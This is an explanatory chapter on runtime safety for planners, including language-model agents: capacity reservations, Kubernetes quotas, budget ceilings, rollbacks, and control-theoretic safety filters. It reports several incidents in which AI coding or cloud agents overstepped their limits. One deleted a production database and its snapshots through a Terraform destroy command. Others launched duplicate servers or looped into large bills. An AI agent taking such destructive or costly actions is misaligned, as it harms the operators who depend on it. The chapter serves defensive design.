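A language model contributes little when the input is already structured. Yuan and colleagues compared their solver set-up with a conventional repair program that uses no language model. The repair program succeeded in 96.8% of the 500 cases, one case fewer than the solver set-up with Gemini, and kept 93% of the existing arrangements. When several things went wrong at once, Gemini with the Z3 solver succeeded in 93.0% of cases and the repair program in 89.0%, partly because the repair program timed out on 12 of the 200 trips. With DeepSeek or Qwen, the solver set-up did worse than the repair program.

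A language model can translate free-text requests for a solver, but the solver may not support what the user wants. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that when the solver has a fixed set of constraints, adding a language model lets users phrase requests more freely but doesn't extend the range of problems the solver can handle. Letting the model write new constraints extends that range, but brings back the risk that some will be wrong.

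For controllers, the model was most useful for improving human work. In a simulation with four guaranteed slices, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 64 attempts per search. On new channel data, the programs it developed from scratch scored 0.327 on average, well below an expert's rule, which scored 0.613. When the search started from the expert's rule, the average rose to 0.677. Pandey and Küpper propose extracting a simple rule from a 5G planner's past choices, which would also move the model's work to before deployment.

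Planning the update of service A doesn't require a language model, because the copies, cores and traffic are already given as numbers and a solver can use them to find plan (c). A model becomes useful when the operator adds "and stay clear of the payroll run". It can look up when the payroll run happens and draft a constraint for the operator to approve.

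## Enforcing limits while the plan runs

Suppose a checker approves plan (c) while the cluster is using 14 of its 16 cores. Before the plan starts, another team launches a job that needs one core. The plan's first action now brings the total to 17 cores instead of 16. The verdict was correct for the state the checker read, but the cluster has changed since then.

Other changes can break an approved plan. Traffic can rise above the 319 requests a second that four copies handle within the SLO. An action can fail halfway, as when a new copy crashes during start-up but keeps its two cores. A command can succeed without the reply reaching the planner. If the planner then repeats the command, the cluster starts two copies instead of one. Commands that state a total, such as "run five copies", are safer than "add a copy" because repeating them changes nothing.

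### Leaving a margin

The simplest protection is to test the plan against a lower ceiling, $C - m$, where $m$ is a safety margin. The size of the margin should depend on how quickly other users take cores and how long the plan waits. Suppose one-core jobs arrive independently, twice an hour on average, and keep running. If six minutes pass between the check and the plan's last start, there is an 18% chance that at least one job arrives and a 1.8% chance that at least two do, so a one-core margin cuts the risk from 18% to 1.8%. If the operator is slow to approve the plan and the wait grows to an hour, the same protection requires a margin of five cores.

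Lowering the ceiling by even one core, to 15, rules out plan (c), which peaks at exactly 16. Only plan (b) then passes the core check, but it breaks the SLO at 240 requests a second. The operator would have to wait for traffic to fall or pay for another core that is usually idle.

### Two plans for the same free cores

Suppose a second planner schedules reports, and tonight's report needs two cores. Both planners read the current total of 14. Each adds its own two cores, gets 16 and passes its check. If both plans run, total use reaches 18 cores. In general, $u + p_1 \le C$ and $u + p_2 \le C$ do not imply $u + p_1 + p_2 \le C$. Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on timing. If the report had started a minute earlier, the update planner would have read 16 and its plan would have failed the check.

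A *reservation* sets capacity aside when the checker approves a plan. To prevent the race, the test and the record must form one indivisible, or *atomic*, operation:

```
atomically:
    if reserved + extra > ceiling:
        refuse the plan
    else:
        reserved = reserved + extra
        approve the plan
```

The running copies have reserved 14 cores. If the update planner's request arrives first, the total becomes 16, and the report planner's request fails because it would raise the total to 18, above the 16-core ceiling. No other request can read or change the total between checking a request against the ceiling and adding its cores. The total starts below the ceiling and no operation can take it above, so it stays within the limit however many planners send requests.

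A database can do this by locking the record while it handles one request. It can instead number each version of the record and accept a change only if the planner read the latest version. If the database rejects a change, the planner reads the new total and tests its plan again.

Plans should reserve everything they need at once. Otherwise, two plans that each need two cores could each reserve one of the last two and wait forever for the other. Reservations also need an expiry time so that a planner that crashes doesn't block its cores indefinitely. A plan that takes longer than expected must then renew its reservation or stop.

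Reserved cores can sit idle. If the operator approves plan (c) an hour before it runs, nobody else can use two of the cores during that hour. A reservation also doesn't stop a job that someone starts without checking the record. It doesn't control customer traffic either, so meeting the SLO still depends on the forecast.

### Checking again before each action

A monitor can repeat the check just before each action, using fresh measurements. It should check the whole remaining plan, because a later action may exceed a limit even if the next one doesn't.

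If the one-core job arrives after the first round of plan (c), the monitor blocks the second start. Service A then has three old copies and one new one, which is enough for the SLO, so the plan can wait until the job ends. Plan (b) is riskier to interrupt. If a three-core job arrives just after the plan has stopped an old copy, the monitor must block the next start, and service A is left with three copies. During the pause, about 3% of requests wait too long. A checker can anticipate this by testing whether the system could safely stay in each intermediate state.

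The measurements have to come from the running system rather than a stored description. *Terraform*, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, keeps a state file listing what already exists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the developer Alexey Grigorev asked the coding agent Claude Code to run a Terraform plan but forgot to upload this file, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources. Asking the cloud provider for a list of existing resources would probably have exposed the error before the plan ran.

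Checking again shortens the time in which the state can change, but two monitors can still read 14 cores in the same second and each approve a start. To prevent this, the system that carries out the command has to do the checking.

### Quotas and admission policies in Kubernetes

*Admission control* means checking each request on arrival and refusing any that breaks a rule. In Kubernetes, requests to create or change objects go through a central program called the API server, whether they come from a person, a script or a language model.

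Administrators divide a cluster into *namespaces*, often one per team, and set a quota for each. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains that the system tracks use in each namespace and rejects any request that would exceed a hard limit, returning error code 403 and a message that identifies the constraint. According to the tutorial *Resource Quotas & LimitRanges*, the server adds the requested amount to the namespace's current use and compares the sum with the quota. It then refuses the request or records the new total, and creates nothing until the check is complete. This resembles the atomic reservation above, but it covers one request rather than a whole plan.

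Quotas count declared amounts, so a container that declares nothing would not be counted. Kubernetes therefore requires containers to declare amounts in namespaces that have a quota for processor time or memory. A related Kubernetes rule, the LimitRange, can fill in default values and set a minimum and maximum for each object.

For the example cluster, the administrator could give service A's namespace 10 cores and service B's 6. Plan (c) would then always have its two extra cores, and the API server would refuse the other team's one-core job if that team's quota were zero. An example from Kubernetes divides a 16-core cluster by giving 10 cores to one team and 4 to another and holding 2 in reserve. If an administrator sets quotas totaling more than 16 cores, the teams' combined requests can exceed the cluster's capacity even when each team stays within its quota.

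A quota is a hard limit only if the planner can't raise it. Kubernetes advises administrators to restrict who may change or delete quotas, for example with an *admission policy*, a condition that matching requests must satisfy. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes a case without such a restriction. A developer at the security firm OX Security used up the company's monthly budget for Cursor, an AI coding tool, within hours. He then found he could raise the limit to over a million dollars, although he wasn't an administrator.

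Neither quotas nor admission policies measure latency. Suppose an agent runs plan (a) under the 10-core quota and ignores error messages. Service A already uses 8 cores, so the API server accepts the first new copy and refuses the other three. The agent then stops the four old copies, leaving only the new one. Core usage stays within the quota throughout, but the remaining copy handles 100 requests a second while 240 arrive, so the queue grows by 140 requests every second and the service is effectively down.

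The API server checked each request separately and had no record of the overall plan. An agent therefore has to stop at the first refusal, and a checker still has to test the whole plan in advance. Kubernetes' update procedure is safer than separate commands from an agent because it limits how many copies can be unavailable.

### The cloud bill for scanning DN42

A cloud quota blocks a request before the provider supplies anything, while a billing alert arrives after the customer has spent the money, often hours later. An incident in May 2026 shows how much this difference can cost.

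DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an AI agent that asked on 9 May to join and index the network. Its operator had given it an Amazon Web Services key that expired the following week. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual cores each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits a second. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which created duplicates.

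The operator shut the agent down after about a day. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. No one has independently confirmed these figures. Kelly points out on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the original messages are not public, so the account relies on Lan Tian and the operator.

According to InfoQ, AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and AWS budgets use the same data. A record of each server launch, by contrast, is available within minutes. If the spending was spread evenly over a day, it came to about $272 an hour, which gives a rough idea of what each control would have done:

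| Control | When it acts | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule denying large servers | at the first launch request | none of the five servers starts |
| Quota of 240 virtual cores | when the agent applies the template again | five servers run, but no duplicates |
| Alert on large launches | within minutes | about $45 spent if the operator reacts within ten minutes |
| Budget alert | up to a day later | most of the money is already gone |

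The controls on servers would not have covered the load balancers and other services. The deny rule, which the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt recommends in InfoQ's article, limits only the size of each server. An agent in a loop could still launch hundreds of small ones, so the account also needs a quota on total cores. If the operator had set a budget, a checker could have compared the plan's estimated cost with it and rejected the plan before the first launch.

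### Turning a budget into a hard ceiling

A program between the agent and a paid service can enforce a budget. Before each call, it checks whether the remaining budget covers the highest possible price. If so, it deducts that price, and if not, it refuses the call. After the call, it refunds the difference between that price and the actual one. If several agents share the budget, the check and deduction have to be one atomic operation. For a rented server, the program can deduct the price of the longest permitted run and switch the server off when that time is up.

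A limit on each call is not enough to control total cost. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* cites a 2026 security guide in which the cost of one conversation turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100, as the model has to process more accumulated text. Each request stays within its own limit, but many long conversations together cost hundreds of dollars.

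Delayed alerts also come too late to stop fast loops. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security company Mandiant in which an accounting agent stuck in a loop made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. The calls averaged about $3.33 each, so a limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have taken effect after roughly four minutes and capped the loss at about $3,300.

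Even a setting that a provider calls a spending cap may not stop spending in time. Morales reports in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* that an attacker used a forgotten key to spend far more than a $1,400 cap.

Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026, a fault led AWS to show some customers estimated bills of billions or even trillions of dollars, including one who normally paid a cent or two a month, according to TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026). An automatic shutdown linked to those estimates would have switched off healthy systems. Counting launches and calls avoids both the delay and this kind of error.

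### Starting with one copy

A *limited rollout* applies a change to a small part of the system and measures the result before continuing. It can show whether the new version of service A works, which quotas and budgets can't. After its first round, plan (c) has one new copy and three old ones, so about a quarter of the traffic, or 60 requests a second, goes to the new version. If the new version fails on 2% of requests, only 0.5% of all requests fail during the trial.

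During a ten-minute pause at this point, the new copy handles 36,000 requests. If none of them fails, the $3/n$ rule puts the failure rate below about 0.01%, assuming the requests are independent and typical. A ten-minute trial at night is weak evidence of how the copy will handle the morning rush, and it can miss faults that appear only after hours of use, such as memory leaks.

A small trial can also miss limits that the change exceeds only at a larger scale. Suppose the database allows 55 connections. Old copies open ten each, but new ones open 14, which nobody knew in advance. Starting the first new copy beside four old ones brings the total to 54, and stopping an old copy lowers it to 44. Starting the second new copy then brings it to 58. The first round stays within the limit, but the operator can use it to measure how many connections a new copy opens. If the operator enters that number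 into the checker and replays the remaining plan, the checker finds the problem before the second round begins.

### Rolling back needs capacity too

If the trial goes badly, the operator can *roll back* to the previous version or setting, as SlicePlanner does when a change fails to improve the network.

A rollback is also a plan, and it can exceed the same ceilings. Suppose the first new copy of service A proves faulty after the one-core job has arrived. The cluster is using 15 cores, so starting an old copy would require 17. Stopping the faulty copy first makes room, but service A then has three copies for 30 seconds. About 230 requests wait too long in that time, more than the 144 that the SLO allows in a minute. Plan (c) should therefore keep its two reserved cores until the operator has confirmed the new version, not just until the last action ends.

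The previous version also has to be usable. If the new version has converted the database to a format the old one can't read, restarting the old copies won't restore the service. The checker can treat such a conversion as a separate action and require a tested backup first.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a message to customers or deleting the only copy of a file. Others can only be compensated for, as when a company refunds a mistaken charge. A planner should put irreversible actions as late as possible, after the steps likely to fail.

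Grigorev's case became serious while the plan was running. He stopped the agent, had it identify the duplicate resources, and then uploaded the missing state file. He expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates. Instead, it followed the file and issued Terraform's "destroy" command. The file also described an older website, so the command deleted both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots meant as its backups. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS support restored the data within about a day.

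A monitor with the rule "the production database exists in every state" would have blocked the command. Deletion protection at the cloud provider also blocks such a command, even if the monitor fails. The snapshots were no help because the same command could delete them, so backups should be kept where the agent can't delete them. Grigorev later added deletion protection, began regularly testing database restores, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

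The cause of another outage is disputed. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the agent's involvement a coincidence. It said the interruption affected only one service, AWS's cost-tracking tool, in one region of mainland China. On either account, narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. Amazon says it now requires a colleague to review access to production systems.

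Human approval is a sensible requirement for irreversible actions, but the state can change while approval is pending. The system should therefore check the plan again after approval, immediately before the action runs.

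## Safety filters around learned planners in physical control

A monitor that blocks an action on a computer cluster can often leave everything as it is until the operator decides what to do. But a car travelling at 30 metres a second keeps moving while its planner works on a new proposal, and a server room keeps heating up. So in physical control, a program that refuses an action must also supply another one.

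*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies safety filters to generative AI. It defines a *safety filter* by three parts: a fallback policy, a monitor that tests each proposed action, and a rule for intervening when an action fails the test.

### States that lead unavoidably to a breach

Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. From 30 metres per second, it needs $30^2/(2 \times 8)$, or about 56 metres, to stop. If a wall is 50 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. A checker that looks only one step ahead would detect the crash too late to prevent it.

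Engineers therefore distinguish the allowed states, which are within all limits, from a smaller *safe set* $S$. From every state in $S$, some permitted action keeps the system in $S$:

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

Here $U$ is the set of actions the equipment can carry out, $W$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for, and $f$ gives the next state. A filter that keeps the system in $S$ will always have an acceptable action at the next step, a property control engineers call *recursive feasibility*.

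*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find a set of safe states from an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking. For each state, a program calculates the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. For a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a wall, with maximum deceleration $a$, that margin is $d - v^2/(2a)$. The state is safe if the margin is at least zero. The resulting set may be smaller than necessary, because a car that can't stop in time might still be able to swerve.

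### A server room close to its limit

The data-centre study *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) uses an SLA that requires the air entering the servers to stay between 18 and 27 °C. Its learned controller receives a penalty for breaking these limits, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them.

Consider a simplified room at 26 °C with the same limits. Each kilowatt of heat that the cooling plant doesn't remove adds 0.1 °C per step, so

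$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.1\,(q_k - c_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the heat produced and $c_k$ the cooling, both in kilowatts. The servers produce 50 kW, and the plant can remove at most 55 kW. To save electricity, the planner proposes 40 kW of cooling, which brings the room to exactly 27 °C. A check of the next state accepts this.

Whether 27 °C is a safe state depends on the heat that may follow:

- If heat never exceeds 55 kW, the plant can hold any temperature, and every state from 18 to 27 °C is safe.
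- If heat can stay at 60 kW indefinitely, the room warms by at least 0.5 °C per step even at full cooling, and no safe set exists.
- Suppose heat is normally 50 kW, but surges to 60 kW can last up to two steps, with at least two normal steps between surges. A surge then adds 1 °C at full cooling, so the room must be at 26 °C or below when it starts. Two normal steps at full cooling bring the temperature back down.

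With such surges, the planner's 40 kW is unsafe even though the next state is within the limit. The filter must require at least 50 kW.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture for factories that avoided software upgrades because a faulty upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and the hazardous states between them. A new, complex controller normally runs the plant, and a simple safety controller can take over. The complex controller can reach the equipment only through the safety unit, so it can't bypass the unit's check.

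In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor accepts a command if the trusted controller can still stabilise the resulting state, and rejects it otherwise. The monitor doesn't have to establish that the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which should fly within the stability limits of its secondary controller. That controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

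Let $R$ be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits forever. If the system starts in $R$, and the monitor accepts a command only when every possible next state is also in $R$, the trusted controller can take over at any step and keep the system within its limits. For this to hold, Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts run on time, and that they keep working under the assumed faults.

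Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright. Audience members could insert any bug into the control software. According to the report, control could improve but not get worse.

The trusted controller for the server room needs a thermostat that reduces cooling before the room gets too cold. With 50 kW of heat, constant full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.5 °C per step, so it would bring the room from 26 °C to the lower limit of 18 °C after 16 steps. The trusted controller also replaces the planner's command completely, so it might choose 55 kW of cooling when 50 kW would be enough.

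The system also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back once the system is safe and stable. If it switched back at the edge of the safe set, the planner's next command could trigger the fallback again, and the two controllers might keep alternating.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer around large models in physical systems, because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal. Separating the model from its evaluator isn't enough to obtain a Simplex guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, separates them but explicitly claims no such guarantee, because its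 evaluator doesn't control a plant in real time.

### Shielding: blocking actions that could break a rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a *shield* in advance from a set of safety rules and an *abstraction* of the environment. The rules are written in temporal logic, and a program converts them into a state machine that detects violations. The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that includes everything the environment might do.

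The program combines them into a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if a rule is broken. To solve the game, the program starts with all states in which no rule has been broken. It removes any state where some observation leaves the controller with no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form a safe set, and the shield permits only actions that lead into it.

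Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could bring the tank to 100. The game for this small system already has 602 states.

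A shield can give the planner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it. If the planner is a language model, constrained decoding or an output check must enforce the list. Pandey and Küpper's projection in the 5G study resembles a shield placed after the planner, but it covers only one decision at a time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the abstraction is correct, no rule is ever broken and the planner always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. A coarse abstraction fits many environments that don't exist, so the shield blocks more actions.

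The guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs from the abstraction, for example because a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second. The construction counts such cases as wins for the controller, so the shield may then permit every action. An operator should also check measurements against the abstraction and switch to a fallback when they contradict it.

*LogicGuard* (2025) puts temporal-logic critics around planners based on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini in simulated environments that include Minecraft. The paper presents the system as a first step and warns against relying too heavily on language models in real robots.

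### Control barrier functions: limiting the approach to the boundary

A shield needs a finite number of states, which is awkward for temperatures and speeds. A *control barrier function* works with continuous quantities. It assigns each state a number $h(x)$ that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside. Ames and colleagues require that

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, the system may approach it quickly. At the boundary, it may not get any closer to leaving.

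The function $h$ qualifies only if some permitted action satisfies this condition in every state. Under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that respects the condition then keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same condition drives it back. The filter chooses the action closest to the planner's proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

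For many machines, the condition is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve this problem at every control step.

The server room changes in discrete steps, so the corresponding condition is $h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$. Let $h = 27 - T$ and $\gamma = 1/5$, so the temperature may close at most one fifth of the remaining distance to 27 °C per step. At 26 °C, the distance is 1 °C, and the temperature may rise by at most 0.2 °C. Each kilowatt of heat left in the room adds 0.1 °C, so at most 2 kW may remain, and the filter raises the planner's cooling from 40 kW to 48 kW. If the condition holds at every step, the distance after $k$ steps is at least $0.8^k$ degrees, and the room never reaches 27 °C.

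In general, the condition demands at least $q_k - 2(27 - T_k)$ kilowatts of cooling. If heat rises to 60 kW after the first step, the plant can't comply:

| Step | Temperature before | Heat | Cooling demanded | Cooling applied | Temperature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 °C | 50 kW | 48.0 kW | 48 kW | 26.2 °C |
| 2 | 26.2 °C | 60 kW | 58.4 kW | 55 kW | 26.7 °C |
| 3 | 26.7 °C | 60 kW | 59.4 kW | 55 kW | 27.2 °C |

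The calculation at step 1 was correct for 50 kW of heat. The mistake was to treat $27 - T$ as a barrier function even though the plant can't satisfy its condition at 60 kW. If heat is known to stay at or below 55 kW, the function is valid because full cooling always satisfies the condition. If two-step surges are possible, the designer has to use $26 - T$ instead whenever a surge could start. The filter then requires 50 kW of cooling at step 1, and a two-step surge ends at exactly 27 °C.

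The example also assumes that heat is constant during each step. If it jumped to 60 kW just after the filter had set 48 kW, the room would reach 27.2 °C within that step. To allow for such jumps, a filter has to use the highest possible heat in its calculations instead of the latest measurement. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how well the theory holds when the system's dynamics differ from the model.

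Limited actuators cause the same problem in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), where teams of language-model agents defend a perimeter against intruders. A barrier filter at the lowest level keeps the defenders from colliding with others. When no action satisfies its conditions, the filter solves a relaxed problem that tolerates some violation. The paper guarantees separation for the next step only if the original problem has a solution. For separation from intruders, the guarantee also requires that the intruders keep a constant velocity. Relaxation would not have protected the server room either, since the best available action was the 55 kW in the table.

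### Predictive safety filters: keeping a way back

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid having to compute the whole safe set in advance. The designer supplies a smaller *terminal set* $S_T$, in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At every step, the filter searches for a plan of $N$ actions that reaches this set:

$$\begin{aligned}
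\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U, \\
& x_N \in S_T,
\end{aligned}$$

where $x_0$ is the current state and $X$ contains the allowed states. If the proposal can be the first action of such a plan, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that leaves a way back. It applies only $u_0$ and searches again at the next step.

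If the search fails at the next step, the filter can follow the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set. After enough failures in a row, the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over. With a perfect model, the filter therefore needs to find a full plan only once, at the start.

Suppose a forecast for the server room predicts 60 kW of heat for two steps, starting at the next step, and at most 55 kW afterward. The planner's 40 kW would lead to 28 °C at the end of the surge, and the barrier filter's 48 kW to 27.2 °C. The predictive filter calculates that 50 kW is enough, because the room then goes from 26 to 26.5 and 27 °C. This filter doesn't need the 26-degree boundary to be worked out beforehand, but it accepts 40 kW if the forecast misses the surge.

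To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps of the plan. In their test, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set covered angles up to 30 degrees from the hanging position. With their settings, the limit shrinks to about 19 degrees by the end of the 20-step plan. The learning controller broke limits without the filter, but with it succeeded after eight attempts without breaking any. The filter also intervened less as the model became more accurate.

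Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem guarantees safety at a chosen probability level if the first search succeeds, feedback can correct small deviations, and the model error is small enough. The theorem proves that a suitable error bound exists but doesn't calculate it. They suggest finding the bound through repeated simulations, which provide weaker evidence than the theorem.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even a small model error can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may exceed its limits during the recovery.

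*Shield-Loco* (2026) applies a predictive filter to a learned walking controller. The filter simulates the planned footholds at every control step and searches for alternatives only if it predicts a violation. The search uses random sampling, which works with complicated dynamics but can miss a safe sequence.

### Slow planners and fast filters

Language models are too slow for many control loops. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o drove a small wheeled robot and could update its commands at most 1.5 times a second. At the prompt's speed limit of 0.5 metres a second, the robot can travel 33 centimetres between updates.

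Designers usually let the model set goals or waypoints over seconds or minutes, while faster programs control the machine. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) applies this approach to driving. A model in the car identifies the layout of the road, a language model in the cloud makes the high-level decision, and a conventional planner computes a path for the fast controller to follow. The controller can keep steering even when the cloud model's answer is late.

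In the server room, a language model could set a target of 26.5 °C for the next hour because electricity is expensive. An ordinary controller would convert the target into cooling power at every step, and the filter would correct that power if necessary. The target is only a preference, so the filter's guarantee still holds if the target is out of date or the model stops responding.

Combining the layers can still be difficult. *ADMM-MCBF-LCA* (2025) lists mismatched time scales among the main obstacles. A pedestrian may now block a waypoint that was clear two seconds ago, and a filter may prevent the collision but not find another route.

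Besides speed, another reason for a filter is to catch wrong answers. In the data-centre experiments of *DCoPilot* (2026), each control decision covers 15 minutes, which gives a language model plenty of time to answer, but a wrong answer would stay in force for the whole interval.

A language model can also help define the limits a safety filter enforces. *From Words to Safety* (2025) converts spoken or written restrictions on a robot's movement into constraints for the filter. This is convenient for users, but a mistranslated restriction weakens the filter, just as a wrong formula weakens a plan checker.

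### Guarantees for any planner

These designs are attractive partly because an operator can replace the planner without repeating the safety analysis. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) shows when this is justified. Testing each proposal separately with a 5% error rate isn't enough, because a planner that keeps proposing actions can get an unsafe one through. The filter should instead calculate a whole set of certified actions without using the proposals. The planner can then choose any action from the set, and further attempts don't increase the risk.

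Wan and colleagues prove that if a planner can reach the equipment only through the filter, the worst planner's chance of getting an unsafe action through equals the chance that the set of actions the filter permits contains one. In the server room, the barrier condition permits any cooling power from 48 to 55 kW at step 1.

The errors still add up over time. If $\alpha_t$ bounds the chance of a faulty set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the fallback or other design assumptions fail, the probability of a violation during the run is at most $\sum_t \alpha_t + \eta$. For a filter that acts every second with an error bound of one in a million per step, $\sum_t \alpha_t$ reaches about 8.6% in a day.

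Wan and colleagues also prove that with poor sensors, a filter must give up some safety or some usefulness. Suppose the heat meter gives the same readings at 50 and 60 kW, and a useful cooling level is safe only at 50 kW. If the filter permits that level 95% of the time at 50 kW, it must also permit it at least 95% of the time at 60 kW. More computing power can't help, because the readings don't distinguish 50 kW from 60 kW.

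### Tests with and without a filter

The clearest recent comparison of learned controllers with and without a safety filter is in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), though the controllers aren't language models. A neural network proposes a sequence of actions, which is faster than solving an optimisation problem at every step. The filter compares the proposal with the remainder of the last accepted plan and uses that remainder if the proposal fails. The learned controllers broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it.

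This result comes from the nominal case, where the filter's model matches the simulated system. The theory predicts no violations in this case, and their absence doesn't show how the filter performs when its model is inaccurate.

The filter's original rule also required each proposal to improve on the existing plan's objective value by a set amount. Over 300 test episodes, the filter applied only 35.7% of the proposals for a vehicle and 4.4% for a robot arm, so the arm was almost always following old plans. A more tolerant rule raised these shares to 98.3% and 97.1%. Each decision, including the filter's check, took less than half a millisecond, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for solving the optimisation problem.

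The evidence for language-model planners is less direct. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tests a model with 1.5 billion parameters on temperature control. A validation agent checks each action and can ask for another. The untrained model was 39.5% accurate, while the trained one kept the temperature in the target zone for 500 steps without overshooting. Both versions had the validation agent, so this comparison shows the effect of training but not whether the check helped. The trained model's temperature curve was nearly identical to the conventional baseline's, which suggests that the language model added little on this task.

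The study with GPT-4o and the wheeled robot compares two filters. One, a reachability filter, calculates where the robot could go over several steps, which lets the robot work closer to obstacles than the other filter does. The reachability filter also has a formal guarantee, which the other lacks, but it needs more computing time.

### Excess caution and deadlock

A filter that allows for every possible disturbance may leave the planner few options. In the server room, if heat never exceeds 55 kW, the planner's original 40 kW was safe, and raising it to 48 kW only delayed the savings. With heat constant at 50 kW, the barrier filter lets the planner save 2 kW at the first step, 1.6 kW at the next and so on, approaching the total that the original proposal would have saved at once. If surges are possible, the extra cooling is necessary. The designer needs good data on the heat load to tell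 which case applies.

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a filter for an antibody production process that adds a margin to each limit. The method tunes the margin, looking for one that reduces violations without being overly cautious. The paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that the process remains stable under the filter's changes.

A system can also be safe but make no progress. Suppose a language model gives a robot a waypoint directly behind a wide cabinet. The controller proposes driving straight ahead, and the barrier filter reduces the speed to zero as the robot gets close. The proposal contains no sideways movement, so the smallest change that avoids a collision is to stop, and the robot stays in front of the cabinet indefinitely.

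If a cabinet blocks the robot's path, the filter can detect this by counting how many commands in a row it has changed, and report the obstacle to the language model. The filter then keeps the robot still while the model chooses a waypoint beside the cabinet. If several new waypoints also fail, a person has to take over. This works for a robot that can safely stop, such as a Mars rover, but a power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance while the planner looks for another plan.

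Frequent interventions also suggest a problem with the planner. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a learning controller may keep choosing unsafe actions if it receives the reward for the action the shield substitutes. The system performs well while the shield is active, so the operator may not notice how much the planner depends on the shield until someone switches it off.

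## Checked plans in power grids and on Mars

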